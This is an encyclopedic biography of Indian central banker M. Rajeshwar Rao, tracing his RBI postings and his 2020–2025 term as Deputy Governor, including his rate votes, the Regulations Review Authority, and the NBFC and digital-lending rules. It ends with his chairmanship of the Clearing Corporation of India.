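# M. Rajeshwar Rao: career at the Reserve Bank of India and term as Deputy Governor

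## Education and career at the Reserve Bank, 1984 to 2020

M. Rajeshwar Rao is an Indian central banker who joined the Reserve Bank of India (RBI) in 1984 and worked there for more than 41 years, the last five as one of its four Deputy Governors. Since January 2026 he has been non-executive chairman of the Clearing Corporation of India (CCIL), a central counterparty, which stands between buyer and seller in a financial trade and guarantees that it settles. These dates come from the profile *Mr. M. Rajeshwar Rao* on CCIL's website.

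### The Reserve Bank and its ranks

The Reserve Bank of India (RBI) opened in 1935, and the government of India has owned it outright since 1949. Under the preamble to its governing law, quoted on the RBI's website, it regulates the issue of banknotes, keeps reserves and aims at stable prices "while keeping in mind the objective of growth". Its work is much wider than this, and its guide for the general public, *RBI's Functions and Working* (2026), has chapters on subjects including payment systems, foreign exchange reserves, the government's debt and consumer protection.

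The guide also has separate chapters on regulation, supervision and enforcement, a distinction that matters because Rao later had charge of regulation. Regulation means writing the rules that banks and other lenders must follow. In June 2012, for instance, the RBI barred banks from charging borrowers a penalty for repaying a floating-rate home loan early. Supervision means checking whether each lender is sound and follows the rules. The Board for Financial Supervision, a committee of the RBI's central board, has overseen this work since the RBI created the committee in November 1994. Enforcement means penalising a lender that breaks a rule, such as a bank that still charges for early repayment of those loans.

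The RBI keeps regulation, supervision and enforcement in different departments. Its list of senior officers for August 2015 shows separate regulation and supervision departments for commercial banks, for co-operative banks and for non-bank lenders (Reserve Bank of India, 2015). The RBI had no enforcement department then, but it had one by October 2020.

A Chief General Manager typically runs one department, though some department heads are titled Chief General Manager-in-Charge or Principal Chief General Manager. Executive Directors rank above them and usually oversee several departments each. In October 2025, P. Vasudevan was responsible for financial technology, information technology, and corporate strategy and budget (except the budget and funds work), according to the Reserve Bank of India's *Portfolio of Executive Directors* (2025). An organisation table from the Reserve Bank shows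 a Chief General Manager of some grade running each of those departments under him. Above the Executive Directors are the Deputy Governors, and then the Governor. In 2014 the Bank had only four Deputy Governors and nine Executive Directors under the Governor, for a staff of more than 17,000, according to its *Governance, Human Resources Development and Organisational Management* (2014).

### Education and undated postings

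The main evidence on Rao's early career comes from two short Reserve Bank of India staff notices, *RBI appoints Shri M. Rajeshwar Rao as New ED* (2016; "ED" means Executive Director) and *Shri M. Rajeshwar Rao appointed as RBI Deputy Governor* (2020). Newspapers and the CCIL profile largely repeat the notices' wording, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears.

Rao has a BA in economics, and an MBA from the University of Cochin in the southern state of Kerala. The wording of the notices leaves it slightly unclear whether the BA is also from Cochin. He is also a Certificated Associate of the Indian Institute of Bankers, a professional qualification that bank staff earn by examination. Neither notice includes a year for any of these qualifications.

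After 1984 he worked in the RBI's regional offices at Ahmedabad, Hyderabad, Chennai and New Delhi. Regional offices do much of the RBI's local business, such as supplying currency and keeping government accounts, while the central office in Mumbai makes policy. He also served in the Foreign Exchange Department, which administers India's rules on buying, selling and moving foreign currency, and the Department of Banking Regulation, which wrote the rules for commercial banks. These two central departments appear only in the 2020 notice.

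None of these postings has a published date, and their order is unknown. The Reserve Bank of India's *Principal Officers* for August 2014 lists a Department of Banking Operations and Development but no Department of Banking Regulation. A year later, it lists the Department of Banking Regulation but not the other. Rao was running other departments on both dates, so he most likely worked on bank regulation years earlier, under the department's old name.

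The RBI's staff notices are good evidence of an officer's rank, place and department, because the bank knows where it posted its own staff. They do not show how long Rao spent in each office, what rank he held there, what he achieved or what part he played in any decision. For about the first 27 years of his career, the only available record is a list of places and departments.

### Banking Ombudsman, New Delhi

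Rao's first post that can be dated is Banking Ombudsman for New Delhi, an RBI official who settles disputes between banks and their customers. The Reserve Bank of India's *Annual Report on Banking Ombudsman Scheme, 2011-12*, which covers the year to June 2012, lists him in the post, and the 2012-13 report lists Rashmi Fauzdar. The RBI generally caps an ombudsman's tenure at three years to protect impartiality, so he probably took the post no earlier than 2009.

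A customer had to complain to the bank first. If the bank rejected the complaint, gave an unsatisfactory answer or did not reply within 30 days, the customer could go to the ombudsman free of charge. The ombudsman checked that the complaint fell under one of 27 permitted grounds and tried to bring the two sides to a settlement. He decided the matter himself only if that failed. He could order the bank to pay the customer's actual loss or ₹1 million, whichever was lower, and in credit card cases he could award up to ₹100,000 for lost time, expenses, harassment and mental anguish. Customers and banks could both appeal to a Deputy Governor.

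The 2012-13 report gives an example of the complaints handled, from an ombudsman's office that the RBI did not name. A bank offered a customer a home loan at 8.25% but was slow to enter his application in its system. It withdrew the scheme in the meantime and made him accept 8.75%. When the ombudsman's office called for the documents, the bank admitted its mistake and credited him with ₹20,896 of excess interest.

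Ombudsmen rarely issued formal orders (awards). In 2011-12, the 15 ombudsman offices across India disposed of 37,455 complaints that met the scheme's conditions for a hearing. Of these, 20,092 ended in a settlement, 17,036 in rejection and 327 in an award. The job was therefore largely to mediate and to screen complaints, and the most common reason for rejection was that the complaint fell outside the permitted grounds.

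The New Delhi office covered Delhi, Jammu and Kashmir, most of Haryana and two districts of Uttar Pradesh. It received 9,583 complaints in 2011-12, more than any other office except Kanpur. It had 22 officers, which meant 436 complaints per officer, compared with a national average of 454. The following year the RBI printed both 9,583 and 9,180 as the office's total for 2011-12, but New Delhi ranks second on either figure. The office had received 12,045 complaints two years earlier. The fall can't safely be credited to Rao, because complaints also fell nationally and he may have been in post for only part of the time.

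The 2011-12 report also describes two projects of the New Delhi office. The office worked with a voluntary consumer organisation to produce the main customer-service documents in Braille and on audio discs, which went to 150 associations of the blind across the country. It also made a short film about the scheme in Hindi and English, for outreach events and later for YouTube. Rao appears in a photograph from an event for soldiers in Leh-Ladakh, in the Himalayas.

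The post was useful experience for a future head of regulation. In the same report, the RBI described complaints as an important source of feedback that had led to many of its customer-service measures. For example, penalties for repaying home loans early had drawn a good number of complaints, and the RBI reported that these fell substantially after it issued its rule on the penalties. There is no record of whether Rao or his office contributed to that rule.

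### Risk monitoring and market operations

By 8 August 2013, Rao was a Chief General Manager at the central office and head of the Risk Monitoring Department, according to the Reserve Bank of India's *Principal Officers* (2013). He was still there on 13 August 2014. The department monitors risks to the RBI itself, such as a failure in its own operations, while supervisors monitor the soundness of commercial banks.

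In the year between these two dates, the RBI was building what it called an enterprise-wide risk management framework, a single system for managing the risks of all its departments and keeping essential services going in an emergency. Its annual report of August 2014 described "considerable progress" towards making the framework fully functional. This was the bank's assessment of its own project, and it did not name Rao. As head of Risk Monitoring he was presumably closely involved, but it is unclear how much of the design was his.

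By 13 August 2015, A.K. Misra was in charge of Risk Monitoring and Rao had moved to the Financial Markets Operations Department, which buys and sells government bonds and foreign currency for the RBI. It also lends to banks or takes in their spare cash to keep short-term interest rates close to the official policy rate. The RBI has a separate Monetary Policy Department for choosing that rate.

By August 2015, Rao headed the Financial Markets Operations Department of the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), and R. Subramanian headed its Financial Markets Regulation Department. In August 2014, the RBI had a single Financial Markets Department under G. Mahalingam, who was promoted to Executive Director in 2014-15, according to the bank's *Annual Report* for that year. The RBI appears to have split Mahalingam's old department and given Rao the trading half.

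### Executive Director, 2016 to 2020

Rao's next promotion also followed a change in Mahalingam's career. Mahalingam took voluntary retirement in 2016, and the RBI made Rao an Executive Director as a result. The RBI's notice is dated 7 November 2016, and Business Today's *M Rajeshwar Rao appointed Deputy Governor of RBI* (2020) gives the same date for the appointment. The RBI explained why there was a vacancy but not why it chose Rao.

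He first oversaw three departments, including Financial Markets Operations, which he had run until his promotion. The other two were the Department of Statistics and Information Management, which collects the RBI's data and runs its surveys, and the International Department, which handles relations with foreign central banks and international bodies.

The day after the promotion, India withdrew its large banknotes from circulation, and people had to take their old notes to the banks. Neither of the RBI's notices about Rao mentions the withdrawal. He may have been closely involved, since market operations departments deal with surplus cash in the banking system, but this is a guess.

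By October 2020 his list had changed. He still had market operations and international relations. Statistics had gone, and he had gained two other departments:

| Department | November 2016 | October 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Financial Markets Operations | Yes | Yes |
| International | Yes | Yes |
| Statistics and Information Management | Yes | No |
| Internal Debt Management | No | Yes |
| Secretary's | No | Yes |

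The Internal Debt Management Department raises the government's domestic borrowing by selling its bonds, and also deals with the finances of India's states. The Secretary's Department handles the business of the central board and its committees. The RBI's notices do not give the dates of the changes or show whether he held any other department in between. Press reports from the week of his next promotion do not settle either point. *Business Today* listed the three departments of 2016 as if they were current, in words very close to the old notice. BloombergQuint's *Rajeshwar Rao Appointed RBI Deputy Governor* said he handled market operations and government debt, which are both on the RBI's own list for 2020 but make up only half of it.

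The addition of government debt widened the job, since one Executive Director now oversaw both the department that sells new government bonds to investors and the department that trades existing ones to steer interest rates. Market operations became more prominent with the COVID-19 pandemic, when the RBI supported the economy with measures including long-term loans to banks and special purchases and sales of bonds. The Reserve Bank of India's public guide lists these measures but does not name the officials behind them. Given his position, Rao probably helped carry out those that fell before October 2020, but his position is not evidence that he devised them.

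According to CCIL, he represented the RBI at the Financial Stability Board, where national authorities co-ordinate financial rules, and at the Network for Greening the Financial System, a group of central banks and supervisors concerned with climate risk. The dates of this work are also unclear. He may have done it while overseeing the International Department or while serving as Deputy Governor.

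Rao's dated posts between 2012 and October 2020 were all outside the departments that write the rules for banks. In them he handled customers' complaints, the RBI's own risks, its market trading and the government's debt. His only known posting in bank regulation is listed without dates in the 2020 notice, which also announced that he would be in charge of the RBI's Department of Regulation as Deputy Governor.

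## Deputy Governor, 2020 to 2025: appointment, departments and departure

Rao became Deputy Governor on 9 October 2020 for a three-year term. He left on 8 October 2025, after two one-year extensions. India's central government made the appointment and granted both extensions, because the law gives it, not the RBI, the power to appoint Deputy Governors.

### How the government chooses Deputy Governors

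The Reserve Bank of India Act of 1934 contains few rules on appointing Deputy Governors. It allows at most four, each for a term of up to five years, and the government can reappoint them. By custom, two of the four come from the RBI's own staff, one is a commercial banker, and one is an economist who oversees monetary policy.

The Act's clause on Deputy Governors sets only their maximum number, though newspapers often describe this division as a legal requirement, as *Shirish Chandra Murmu appointed RBI deputy governor, effective Oct 9* (Goel, 2025) does. The division is a custom, and the government applies it loosely. In October 2020, three of the four Deputy Governors were insiders, because Michael Patra, the economist among them, came from the RBI's specialist staff. In late 2024 the finance ministry advertised a Deputy Governor's post, evidently Patra's, since it set the age limit as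 of the day after his term ended. The advertisement, *Applications invited for the post of Deputy Governor, Reserve Bank of India* (Department of Financial Services, 2024), asked for 25 years in public administration or public financial institutions, or exceptional merit in a relevant field. It did not mention economics, and it allowed the selection panel to recommend someone who had not applied.

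Seniority does not entitle an Executive Director to the job either. In 2005 the government chose Usha Thorat over a colleague who had become an Executive Director a month before her, and he went to court. Chief Justice Mukundakam Sharma of the Delhi High Court dismissed his appeal in *P.K. Biswas vs Union Of India (Uoi) And Ors* (2007). The court held that the post is a fresh appointment by the government, at the level of the RBI's board, rather than a promotion.

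The judgment also describes in unusual detail how an internal appointment worked at the time. The RBI's Governor compared the candidates and recommended Thorat in a letter to the finance ministry. The ministry agreed, and then the cabinet secretary (India's most senior civil servant), the home minister and the prime minister approved the proposal in turn. The Governor's opinion therefore carried great weight, and no written criteria limited it. Sharma said the government should write such criteria.

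By 2020 the Financial Sector Regulatory Appointment Search Committee was comparing candidates for deputy governor. It consisted of the cabinet secretary, the RBI's Governor, the finance ministry's secretary for financial services and two independent members, according to BloombergQuint's *Cabinet Secretary-led panel interviews eight candidates for RBI deputy governor's post* (2020). The committee interviews candidates and sends a name to the Appointments Committee of the Cabinet, which the prime minister heads, for final approval.

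### The selection of 2020

The vacancy arose when N.S. Vishwanathan, the Deputy Governor in charge of regulation, left on 31 March 2020 for health reasons. His extended term was due to run until 3 July (Reserve Bank of India, *Shri N.S. Vishwanathan re-appointed as RBI Deputy Governor*, 2019). The remaining three Deputy Governors covered all the departments in the meantime. M.K. Jain, the commercial banker among them, was in charge of both regulation and supervision from 1 April (Reserve Bank of India, *Portfolios of Deputy Governors*, 2020).

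The government reserved the post for an internal candidate but took more than six months to fill it. The panel first planned its interviews for 23 July, according to Business Standard's *Eight shortlisted for post of RBI deputy governor, interview on July 23*. It held a preliminary meeting on 7 August and moved the interviews to 21 August, to be held by video, according to Business Standard's *Cabinet Secy-led panel to select candidate for RBI deputy governor on Fri*.

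All 12 of the RBI's Executive Directors were eligible, and eight chose to take part, according to ThePrint's *Interviews for RBI deputy governor post likely on 22 August*. The four who opted out were the chief financial officer, two members of the specialist staff and an Executive Director for supervision. ThePrint's unnamed sources said Rao was the top contender and the most senior. They also named Lily Vadera, the Executive Director for regulation, and Rabi Narayan Mishra, an Executive Director for supervision.

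On paper, Vadera's job matched the vacancy more closely than Rao's, which was mostly in markets and government debt. The government announced its choice without explaining it. Seniority probably helped Rao, given what the sources had said before the interviews, but the 2005 case shows it did not guarantee him the post.

The Appointments Committee of the Cabinet approved Rao's appointment on 7 October 2020, according to Rediff's *M Rajeshwar Rao appointed as RBI deputy governor* (2020). The formal notification followed on 8 October, and he took over the next day. The post paid a fixed ₹225,000 a month plus allowances.

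### His departments

The RBI's Deputy Governors divide its departments among themselves, and the RBI publishes a new list whenever the division changes. In its first list after Rao's appointment, the Reserve Bank of India (2020) gave him six departments. He took over regulation, communication and risk monitoring from Jain, and enforcement, legal affairs and inspection from B.P. Kanungo, the other Deputy Governor from the RBI's own ranks. The Inspection Department audits the RBI itself, while the Department of Supervision inspects banks.

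By this time the RBI had replaced the separate departments it had in 2015 with a single Department of Regulation. The job therefore covered both banks and non-banking financial companies, which lend or invest without a banking licence.

Rao's list changed six times in five years:

| In force from | Number | Departments added | Departments removed | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 October 2020 | 6 | Regulation, Communication, Enforcement, Inspection, Legal, Risk Monitoring | – | Rao's appointment |
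| 5 April 2021 | 10 | Currency Management, Payment and Settlement Systems, Foreign Exchange, Internal Debt Management | – | End of Kanungo's term |
| 3 May 2021 | 6 | – | The four added in April | T. Rabi Sankar's appointment |
| 22 June 2023 | 9 | Supervision, Consumer Education and Protection, Financial Inclusion and Development | – | Jain's departure |
| 26 June 2023 | 5 | – | The three added on 22 June, and Inspection | Swaminathan Janakiraman's appointment |
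| 15 January 2025 | 11 | Monetary Policy, Economic and Policy Research, Statistics and Information Management, International, Secretary's, Co-ordination | – | End of Patra's term |
| 2 May 2025 | 6 | – | Monetary Policy, Economic and Policy Research, Statistics and Information Management, International, Communication | Poonam Gupta's appointment |

Four departments are on all seven lists: regulation, enforcement, legal affairs and risk monitoring. So Rao was in charge of regulation for his whole term. The lists don't show how he divided his time or how much he changed his staff's drafts.

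Rao's list of departments grew three times, each time because another Deputy Governor's post was vacant. In April 2021 the Reserve Bank of India (2021) gave him four of Kanungo's ten departments. He knew two of them, Foreign Exchange and Internal Debt Management, from earlier posts. He held the four for 28 days, until the Reserve Bank of India (2021) moved them all to Sankar from 3 May.

The expansion of Rao's portfolio in June 2023 was even shorter. After Jain left, Rao took charge of supervision from Thursday 22 June (Reserve Bank of India, 2023). He held regulation, supervision and enforcement together for four days, including a weekend, before supervision went to Janakiraman the following Monday (Reserve Bank of India, *Portfolios of Deputy Governors*, 2023). That was too short to count as experience of running bank supervision. For the rest of his term, Rao wrote rules and a colleague's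 department checked compliance with them.

A more important increase in Rao's responsibilities came in January 2025. Patra's term ended on 14 January before the government had found a successor, so the RBI had to divide 33 departments among the three remaining deputy governors. The Reserve Bank of India's *Portfolios of Deputy Governors* (2025), in force from 15 January, assigned Rao six of Patra's eleven entries, including monetary policy, economic research and statistics. The two financial-market departments went to Sankar, although Rao had run one of them.

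Rao took charge of monetary policy as the most senior Deputy Governor, according to Outlook Business' *RBI Rejigs portfolios of Deputy Governors as MD Patra's Term Ends* (2025). The role came with a seat and a vote on the six-member Monetary Policy Committee, which sets the policy interest rate. Asoodani (2025), in *Four candidates in race for vacant RBI Deputy Governor post*, described him in February as overseeing the department "in the interim" while the search panel considered four candidates for the vacant post.

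Gupta took over monetary policy on 2 May 2025, after Rao had held it for about three and a half months. Under the Reserve Bank of India's *Portfolios of Deputy Governors* (2025), dated the same day, she also took over communication, which Rao had held since 2020. He kept the Secretary's Department and "Co-ordination", both formerly Patra's. The RBI gives co-ordination to its most senior Deputy Governor, and Kanungo, Jain and Patra each held it before Rao.

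Short accounts of his career can obscure these changes. For example, CCIL names five departments that he led as Deputy Governor, all from his final list. They include the Secretary's Department, which he oversaw as Deputy Governor only from January 2025, but not monetary policy.

### Two extensions and a successor

Rao's original term was due to end in October 2023. The government reappointed him for one year from 9 October 2023, as The Hindu (2023) reported. It did so again a year later, according to the Reserve Bank of India's *Shri M. Rajeshwar Rao re-appointed as RBI Deputy Governor* (2024). He kept the same departments both times. News On AIR's *Govt extends tenure of RBI Deputy Governor for 1 year* (2024) listed the five he had held since June 2023.

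All three appointments were for a fixed period "or until further orders, whichever is earlier", which allowed the government to end them early. The Act permits terms of up to five years, so the government could have given Rao a longer extension. But one-year extensions were common. Vishwanathan, Kanungo and Patra all received them, so Rao's are not a sign that the government had doubts about him.

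The Act limits each term to five years but sets no limit on total service, so it did not require Rao to leave after five years. In 2007 Sharma described an accepted practice that a Deputy Governor served for five years or until the age of 62, whichever came first, although the Act contains no such age limit. It is unclear whether this practice still applied in 2025, and the notices of Rao's appointments do not mention an age.

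Rao left when his tenure ended on 8 October 2025, according to the Reserve Bank of India's *XI. Governance, Human Resources and Organisational Management* (2026), a chapter of its annual report. This time there was no gap, as the government had appointed his successor, Shirish Chandra Murmu, on 30 September for three years starting on or after 9 October (Reserve Bank of India, 2025).

Like Rao, Murmu was an Executive Director and a career central banker, who joined the RBI in 1991. His recent work was closer to the new job than Rao's had been in 2020. He was overseeing the Department of Supervision and had chaired an internal group on the regulation of banks and non-bank lenders, according to the RBI's *Shri Shirish Chandra Murmu takes over as RBI Deputy Governor* (2025).

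Murmu took over only part of Rao's portfolio. Under the Reserve Bank of India's *Portfolios of Deputy Governors* (2025), dated 9 October, he took regulation and enforcement from Rao, communication from Gupta, and the department for government and bank accounts from Sankar. Legal affairs went to Janakiraman. Risk monitoring and the Secretary's Department went to Sankar. The Reserve Bank explained that Sankar also took over co-ordination because he was now the most senior of the four. Regulation and enforcement thus stayed under one Deputy Governor and supervision under another.

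### Chairman of the Clearing Corporation of India

Less than three months later, on 30 December 2025, CCIL's board chose Rao as its chairman. The RBI approved the choice on 8 January 2026, and his term runs until January 2029. The previous chairman, R. Gandhi, was also a former Deputy Governor.

CCIL protects traders against the risk that the other side of a deal will fail to pay or deliver. Suppose one bank agrees to sell another ₹1 billion of government bonds. CCIL buys the bonds from the first bank and sells them to the second. If the second bank collapses before paying, CCIL still pays the first. CCIL is then left with the bonds and loses money if their price has fallen, so it collects collateral from its members in advance to cover such losses. It also offsets each member's purchases against its sales, so that much less money has to change hands.

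The arrangement makes individual trades safer, but it concentrates risk in one company, CCIL. The credit-rating agency ICRA describes CCIL as the only firm in India that clears and settles government securities, foreign-exchange forwards (agreements to exchange currencies later) and triparty repos (short-term loans against securities, with a third party managing the collateral). The RBI has also made it the only clearing agency for trades in existing government bonds. ICRA gives CCIL its top rating, AAA, and now rates ₹450 billion of the company's bank credit lines, up from ₹250 billion.

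Rao's years in charge of the RBI's market operations fit the post well. As non-executive chairman, he leads the board, while the managing director runs the company. He is also an independent director, which means he is meant to have no significant financial ties to the company.

Such a move raises concern mainly because CCIL depends on the RBI for its authority to operate. An official who expects a job at a regulated company might treat it leniently, and the company might benefit from its chairman's contacts among his former colleagues. There is no evidence of either here. Rao's portfolio as Deputy Governor also somewhat reduces the concern about lenient treatment. Of the two RBI departments closest to CCIL's business, he was responsible for payment systems for only 28 days in 2021 and never for financial-market regulation.

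The RBI Act's provisions on a Deputy Governor's appointment and term do not restrict later jobs, but other rules or the conditions of his own appointment might. The RBI approved this job, but it was also the institution he had just left.

CCIL's shareholders were due to vote on the appointments of Rao and a new managing director, Nand Kishore, at a meeting on 30 July 2026. Kishore has been in office since August 2026, according to CCIL's *Mr. Nand Kishore*. The meeting therefore seems to have gone ahead as planned, and the shareholders probably approved Rao's appointment too.

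## Rules and decisions of his term

As Deputy Governor, Rao voted twice on India's policy interest rate, led a one-year review of the RBI's rules and oversaw its Department of Regulation. The law requires the RBI to publish how each member of the rate-setting committee voted and why, so his votes are the easiest of these to attribute to him. The department's rules are the hardest because the RBI issues them as an institution.

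### Two votes to cut interest rates

Rao sat on the Monetary Policy Committee for two meetings, in February and April 2025. The committee votes on the repo rate, at which the RBI lends to banks for short periods against securities. The committee aims for inflation of 4%, give or take two percentage points.

In February 2025, all six members of the Monetary Policy Committee, including Rao, voted to cut the repo rate from 6.5% to 6.25%, according to the Reserve Bank of India's *Minutes of the Monetary Policy Committee Meeting, February 5 to 7, 2025* (2025). Informist's *Growth concerns overpowered inflation at MPC's Feb 5-7 meet* (2025) reported that this was the first cut in nearly five years.

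Rao wrote that growth and inflation had both slowed since December. The economy was growing by 6.4% a year, less than expected, and weak investment was slowing it. Food makes up about 46% of India's consumer price index but had caused around 70% of December's inflation, and he expected a good winter harvest to bring food prices down. The RBI projected average inflation of 4.2% for 2025-26, so he saw room to support growth. He warned that bad weather could still damage the crop and that volatile markets could make imports more expensive. He therefore also voted to keep the committee's "neutral" stance, which left it free to move rates in either direction.

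By the April meeting, the United States had announced tariffs on imports from most countries. Inflation had fallen to 3.6%, and the RBI had lowered its growth forecast for 2025-26 from 6.7% to 6.5%. Rao noted that the US was India's largest export market and said the uncertainty called for "decisive policy support to growth". He and the other five members voted to cut the repo rate again, to 6%, according to the RBI's *Minutes of the Monetary Policy Committee Meeting, April 7 to 9, 2025* (2025). He also supported changing the stance from neutral to "accommodative", which meant the next move would not be a rise. Together, the two cuts reduced the interest on a ₹1 million loan tied to the repo rate by about ₹5,000 a year.

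Both cuts would have passed without his vote. His statements stay close to the committee's joint resolutions, and he did not comment on the points on which his colleagues differed. Nagesh Kumar, an outside member, raised the idea of a half-point cut at both meetings. Saugata Bhattacharya, another outside member, had reservations about the accommodative stance and accepted it only after hearing that it did not commit the committee to further cuts.

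Rao disagreed with one colleague about past monetary policy. In February Ram Singh, the third outside member, wrote that excessively tight policy had made the slowdown worse. Rao wrote that monetary policy had kept growth and inflation in balance through COVID-19, the war in Ukraine and repeated jumps in food prices. That may have been his own judgement, but a senior official of the bank that had set the policy would be expected to say the same.

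### The Regulations Review Authority

In April 2021 the RBI appointed Rao as its Regulations Review Authority for one year from 1 May. It had run a similar review in 1999. The RBI's *Constitution of the Regulations Review Authority 2.0* (2021) required him to remove redundant and duplicate instructions, reduce the paperwork that lenders had to file, improve the way the RBI published its rules, and ask lenders what they found difficult.

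The remit excluded individual disputes and questions of monetary or banking policy, so Rao could use the review to recommend that banks file a form online, but not to decide how much capital they should hold.

Suggestions came from outside and inside the RBI. An advisory group of six people from the industry, including compliance officers from ICICI Bank and HSBC India, invited comments from lenders and trade bodies in May and June 2021. Its chairman, Swaminathan J., was then a managing director of State Bank of India and later became the RBI's Deputy Governor for supervision. Officers from 11 RBI departments searched their own rules for obsolete or contradictory instructions. The RBI's training colleges and ombudsman offices, where Rao had once worked, also sent suggestions. The National Law School of India University compared how regulators in places such as Britain, Singapore and Hong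 Kong issue their rules. Four Executive Directors assisted Rao, including Murmu, who later succeeded him.

The most visible result was the withdrawal of 714 circulars, the letters in which the RBI sends instructions to lenders. The Reserve Bank of India's *Regulations Review Authority (RRA 2.0)* (2022) gives the totals for the four rounds, and the review's final report breaks them down by department:

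| Date | Circulars withdrawn | From the Department of Regulation | From other departments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 November 2021 | 150 | 18 | 132 |
| 18 February 2022 | 100 | 55 | 45 |
| 2 May 2022 | 225 | 208 | 17 |
| 13 May 2022 | 239 | 47 | 192 |
| Total | 714 | 328 | 386 |

The review gave Rao some influence beyond his own portfolio, because more than half of the circulars came from departments he did not oversee at the time, mainly those for financial inclusion and payment systems.

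But the withdrawals changed little of what lenders had to do, because newer instructions had already replaced these circulars. Until the RBI formally cancelled them, a compliance officer could find an old circular and its replacement on the RBI's website with nothing to show which one applied.

The review's work on returns, the regular reports that lenders file with the RBI, saved lenders a good deal of paper but did little to reduce what they had to report. Rao recommended that the RBI merge, discontinue or move online 65 of about 270 returns. The final report lists 55 of the 65 as only moving online. It lists eight as ending, but lenders still had to send the information in two of those to another RBI department.

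Rao sent his final report to the Governor, Shaktikanta Das, on 10 June 2022. Most of its proposals concern how the RBI should write rules in future. According to the Reserve Bank of India's *Report of the Regulations Review Authority 2.0* (2022), the main ones were:

- Each major rule should begin with a short statement of its purpose.
- The RBI should publish drafts for comment where possible. It already did so in most cases, and urgent rules would be exempt.
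- Departments should review every return at least once every three years.
- A return introduced for a temporary need should lapse after six months unless an internal group approves an extension.
- Drafters should avoid vague words such as "generally" and "ordinarily" in the binding parts of a rule.

The report also suggested handbooks summarising the rules for quick reference. The Department of Regulation later compiled one, according to Legality Simplified's *Regulations at a Glance*.

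### How far the review went

Rao's report acknowledged that more obsolete rules remained. It called finding them "a mammoth task" and left it to the individual departments.

In its next clean-up, on 28 November 2025, the RBI replaced all of the Department of Regulation's instructions with 244 Master Directions, each of which gathers the rules on one subject for one type of lender or other regulated firm. It also withdrew 9,445 circulars (Reserve Bank of India (2025)). The new directions include the contents of roughly 3,500 earlier instructions. The RBI scrapped another 5,673 circulars as obsolete, according to DT Next's *RBI repeals 5,673 circulars in consolidation exercise, creates 244 master directions*. The oldest dated from 1944 and concerned loans against government securities.

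Rao's review had withdrawn 328 of the same department's circulars, about 5% of the total that the two exercises removed as obsolete. The comparison is a little unfair to him, since some of the 5,673 will have become obsolete after 2022. But because some date back to the 1940s, his review probably missed thousands.

It also had fewer people than the 2025 consolidation, to which the RBI assigned 37 officers, according to Business Standard. In his report, Rao thanked a secretariat of seven, though officers in other departments also helped.

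The RBI has described the consolidation as carrying forward Rao's review. Neither changed policy. The RBI received more than 770 comments on the drafts and set aside those that asked for changes to the rules. Rao's report had proposed that Master Directions keep binding rules, advice, common questions and worked examples in four separate parts. The 2025 directions instead put them all in one continuous text, according to the Reserve Bank of India's *Explanatory Note on Consolidation of Regulations*. In July 2026 the RBI extended the exercise to its Department of Supervision and issued 64 more directions (Reserve Bank of India, *Consolidation of Supervisory Instructions*, 2026).

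### Grading non-bank lenders by size and risk

The two best-documented rules of Rao's term concern lenders outside the traditional banking model. One is a framework for non-banking financial companies (NBFCs), set out in the Reserve Bank of India's *Scale Based Regulation (SBR)* (2021). Some of these companies had grown large enough for their failure to hurt the wider financial system. The framework, most of which took effect in October 2022, therefore applies stricter rules to larger and riskier companies. It sorts them into four layers:

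| Layer | Which companies belong to it |
|---|---|
| Base | Companies that take no deposits and have assets below ₹10 billion, and some specialised types such as peer-to-peer lending platforms |
| Middle | All deposit-takers, other companies with assets of ₹10 billion or more, and types such as housing finance companies |
| Upper | The ten largest eligible companies, and others that the RBI selects with a scoring method |
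| Top | Ideally none; the RBI can move an Upper Layer company here if it poses much greater risk to the system |

An imaginary company that lends to small shops, accepts no deposits and has assets of ₹50 billion would belong in the Middle Layer. It would have to work out how much capital its risks require and appoint a chief compliance officer. It could expose no more than 25% of its Tier 1 capital, broadly its shareholders' funds, to any single borrower. If it had ₹8 billion of this capital, it could lend one borrower at most ₹2 billion.

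If the company grows and the RBI moves it to the Upper Layer, it needs common equity, the strongest form of capital, equal to at least 9% of its assets, with riskier assets counting for more. It must also list its shares on a stock exchange within three years. Its board has three months to adopt a plan for meeting the Upper Layer's requirements, and the company has 24 months in all to meet them. The stricter rules then apply for at least five years, even if the company no longer meets the criteria, unless it has scaled back as part of a deliberate strategy. Without the five-year minimum, a company near the threshold could move in and out of the stricter regime from year to year.

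Some of the changes apply to every layer. For example, all NBFCs must now classify a loan as non-performing once a payment is more than 90 days late. Base Layer companies had until March 2026 to meet that standard. The minimum capital for an ordinary lending company is also rising in steps, from ₹20 million to ₹100 million by March 2027.

The RBI also eased requirements for some companies. It had previously treated companies that took no deposits as systemically important once their assets reached ₹5 billion. It raised that threshold to ₹10 billion, so most companies between the two figures moved down to the Base Layer.

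The RBI filled in the details later. In April 2022, for example, it issued *Scale Based Regulation (SBR) for NBFCs*, on the 9% capital requirement. In November 2025, it moved its NBFC rules into the new Master Directions.

### The path of a digital loan

The other rule deals with loans that people take out through apps. The lender is often a bank or NBFC that the borrower never meets, while a separate firm, which the RBI calls a lending service provider, runs the app, finds the customers and may collect the repayments. Under the RBI's *Guidelines on Digital Lending* (2022), the lender remains responsible for what this firm does.

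Under the rules, if a woman borrows ₹20,000 through an app, the lender has to pay the money from its own account directly into her bank account, and she has to repay it directly into the lender's account. The firm behind the app can't hold the money, even briefly in a pooled account. It can't charge her a fee either, so the lender has to pay for the firm's services.

There are a few exceptions. Two regulated lenders that share a loan can pass money between themselves, and a loan for a specific purpose can go straight to the final recipient, such as the shop selling the borrower a refrigerator.

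Before a borrower signs, the lender must give her a standard fact sheet showing the full yearly cost of the loan, and the lender can't add any charge that isn't on the sheet. For loans of seven days or more, the lender must give her at least three days to return the money and pay only the cost for the days she had it. At a yearly cost of 36.5%, returning a ₹20,000 loan after three days would cost her ₹60.

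The rules also bar lending apps from reading a borrower's contacts, call logs or files. With the borrower's consent, an app can use the phone's camera, microphone or location once, to sign the borrower up and check their identity.

Lawyers complained that parts of the rules were vague. The RBI required lenders to comply in both "letter and spirit". The law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas, in *guidelines on digital lending first impressions and questions*, read this as leaving the RBI room to act against any structure that got round the rules' intention, and expected lenders to become cautious about new business models as a result. A commentary published by Conventus Law objected that the RBI had not exhaustively defined lending apps and service providers, leaving it uncertain which companies the rules covered. The definition of a service provider is broad and includes any agent that carries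 out even part of one of the lender's functions, such as finding customers.

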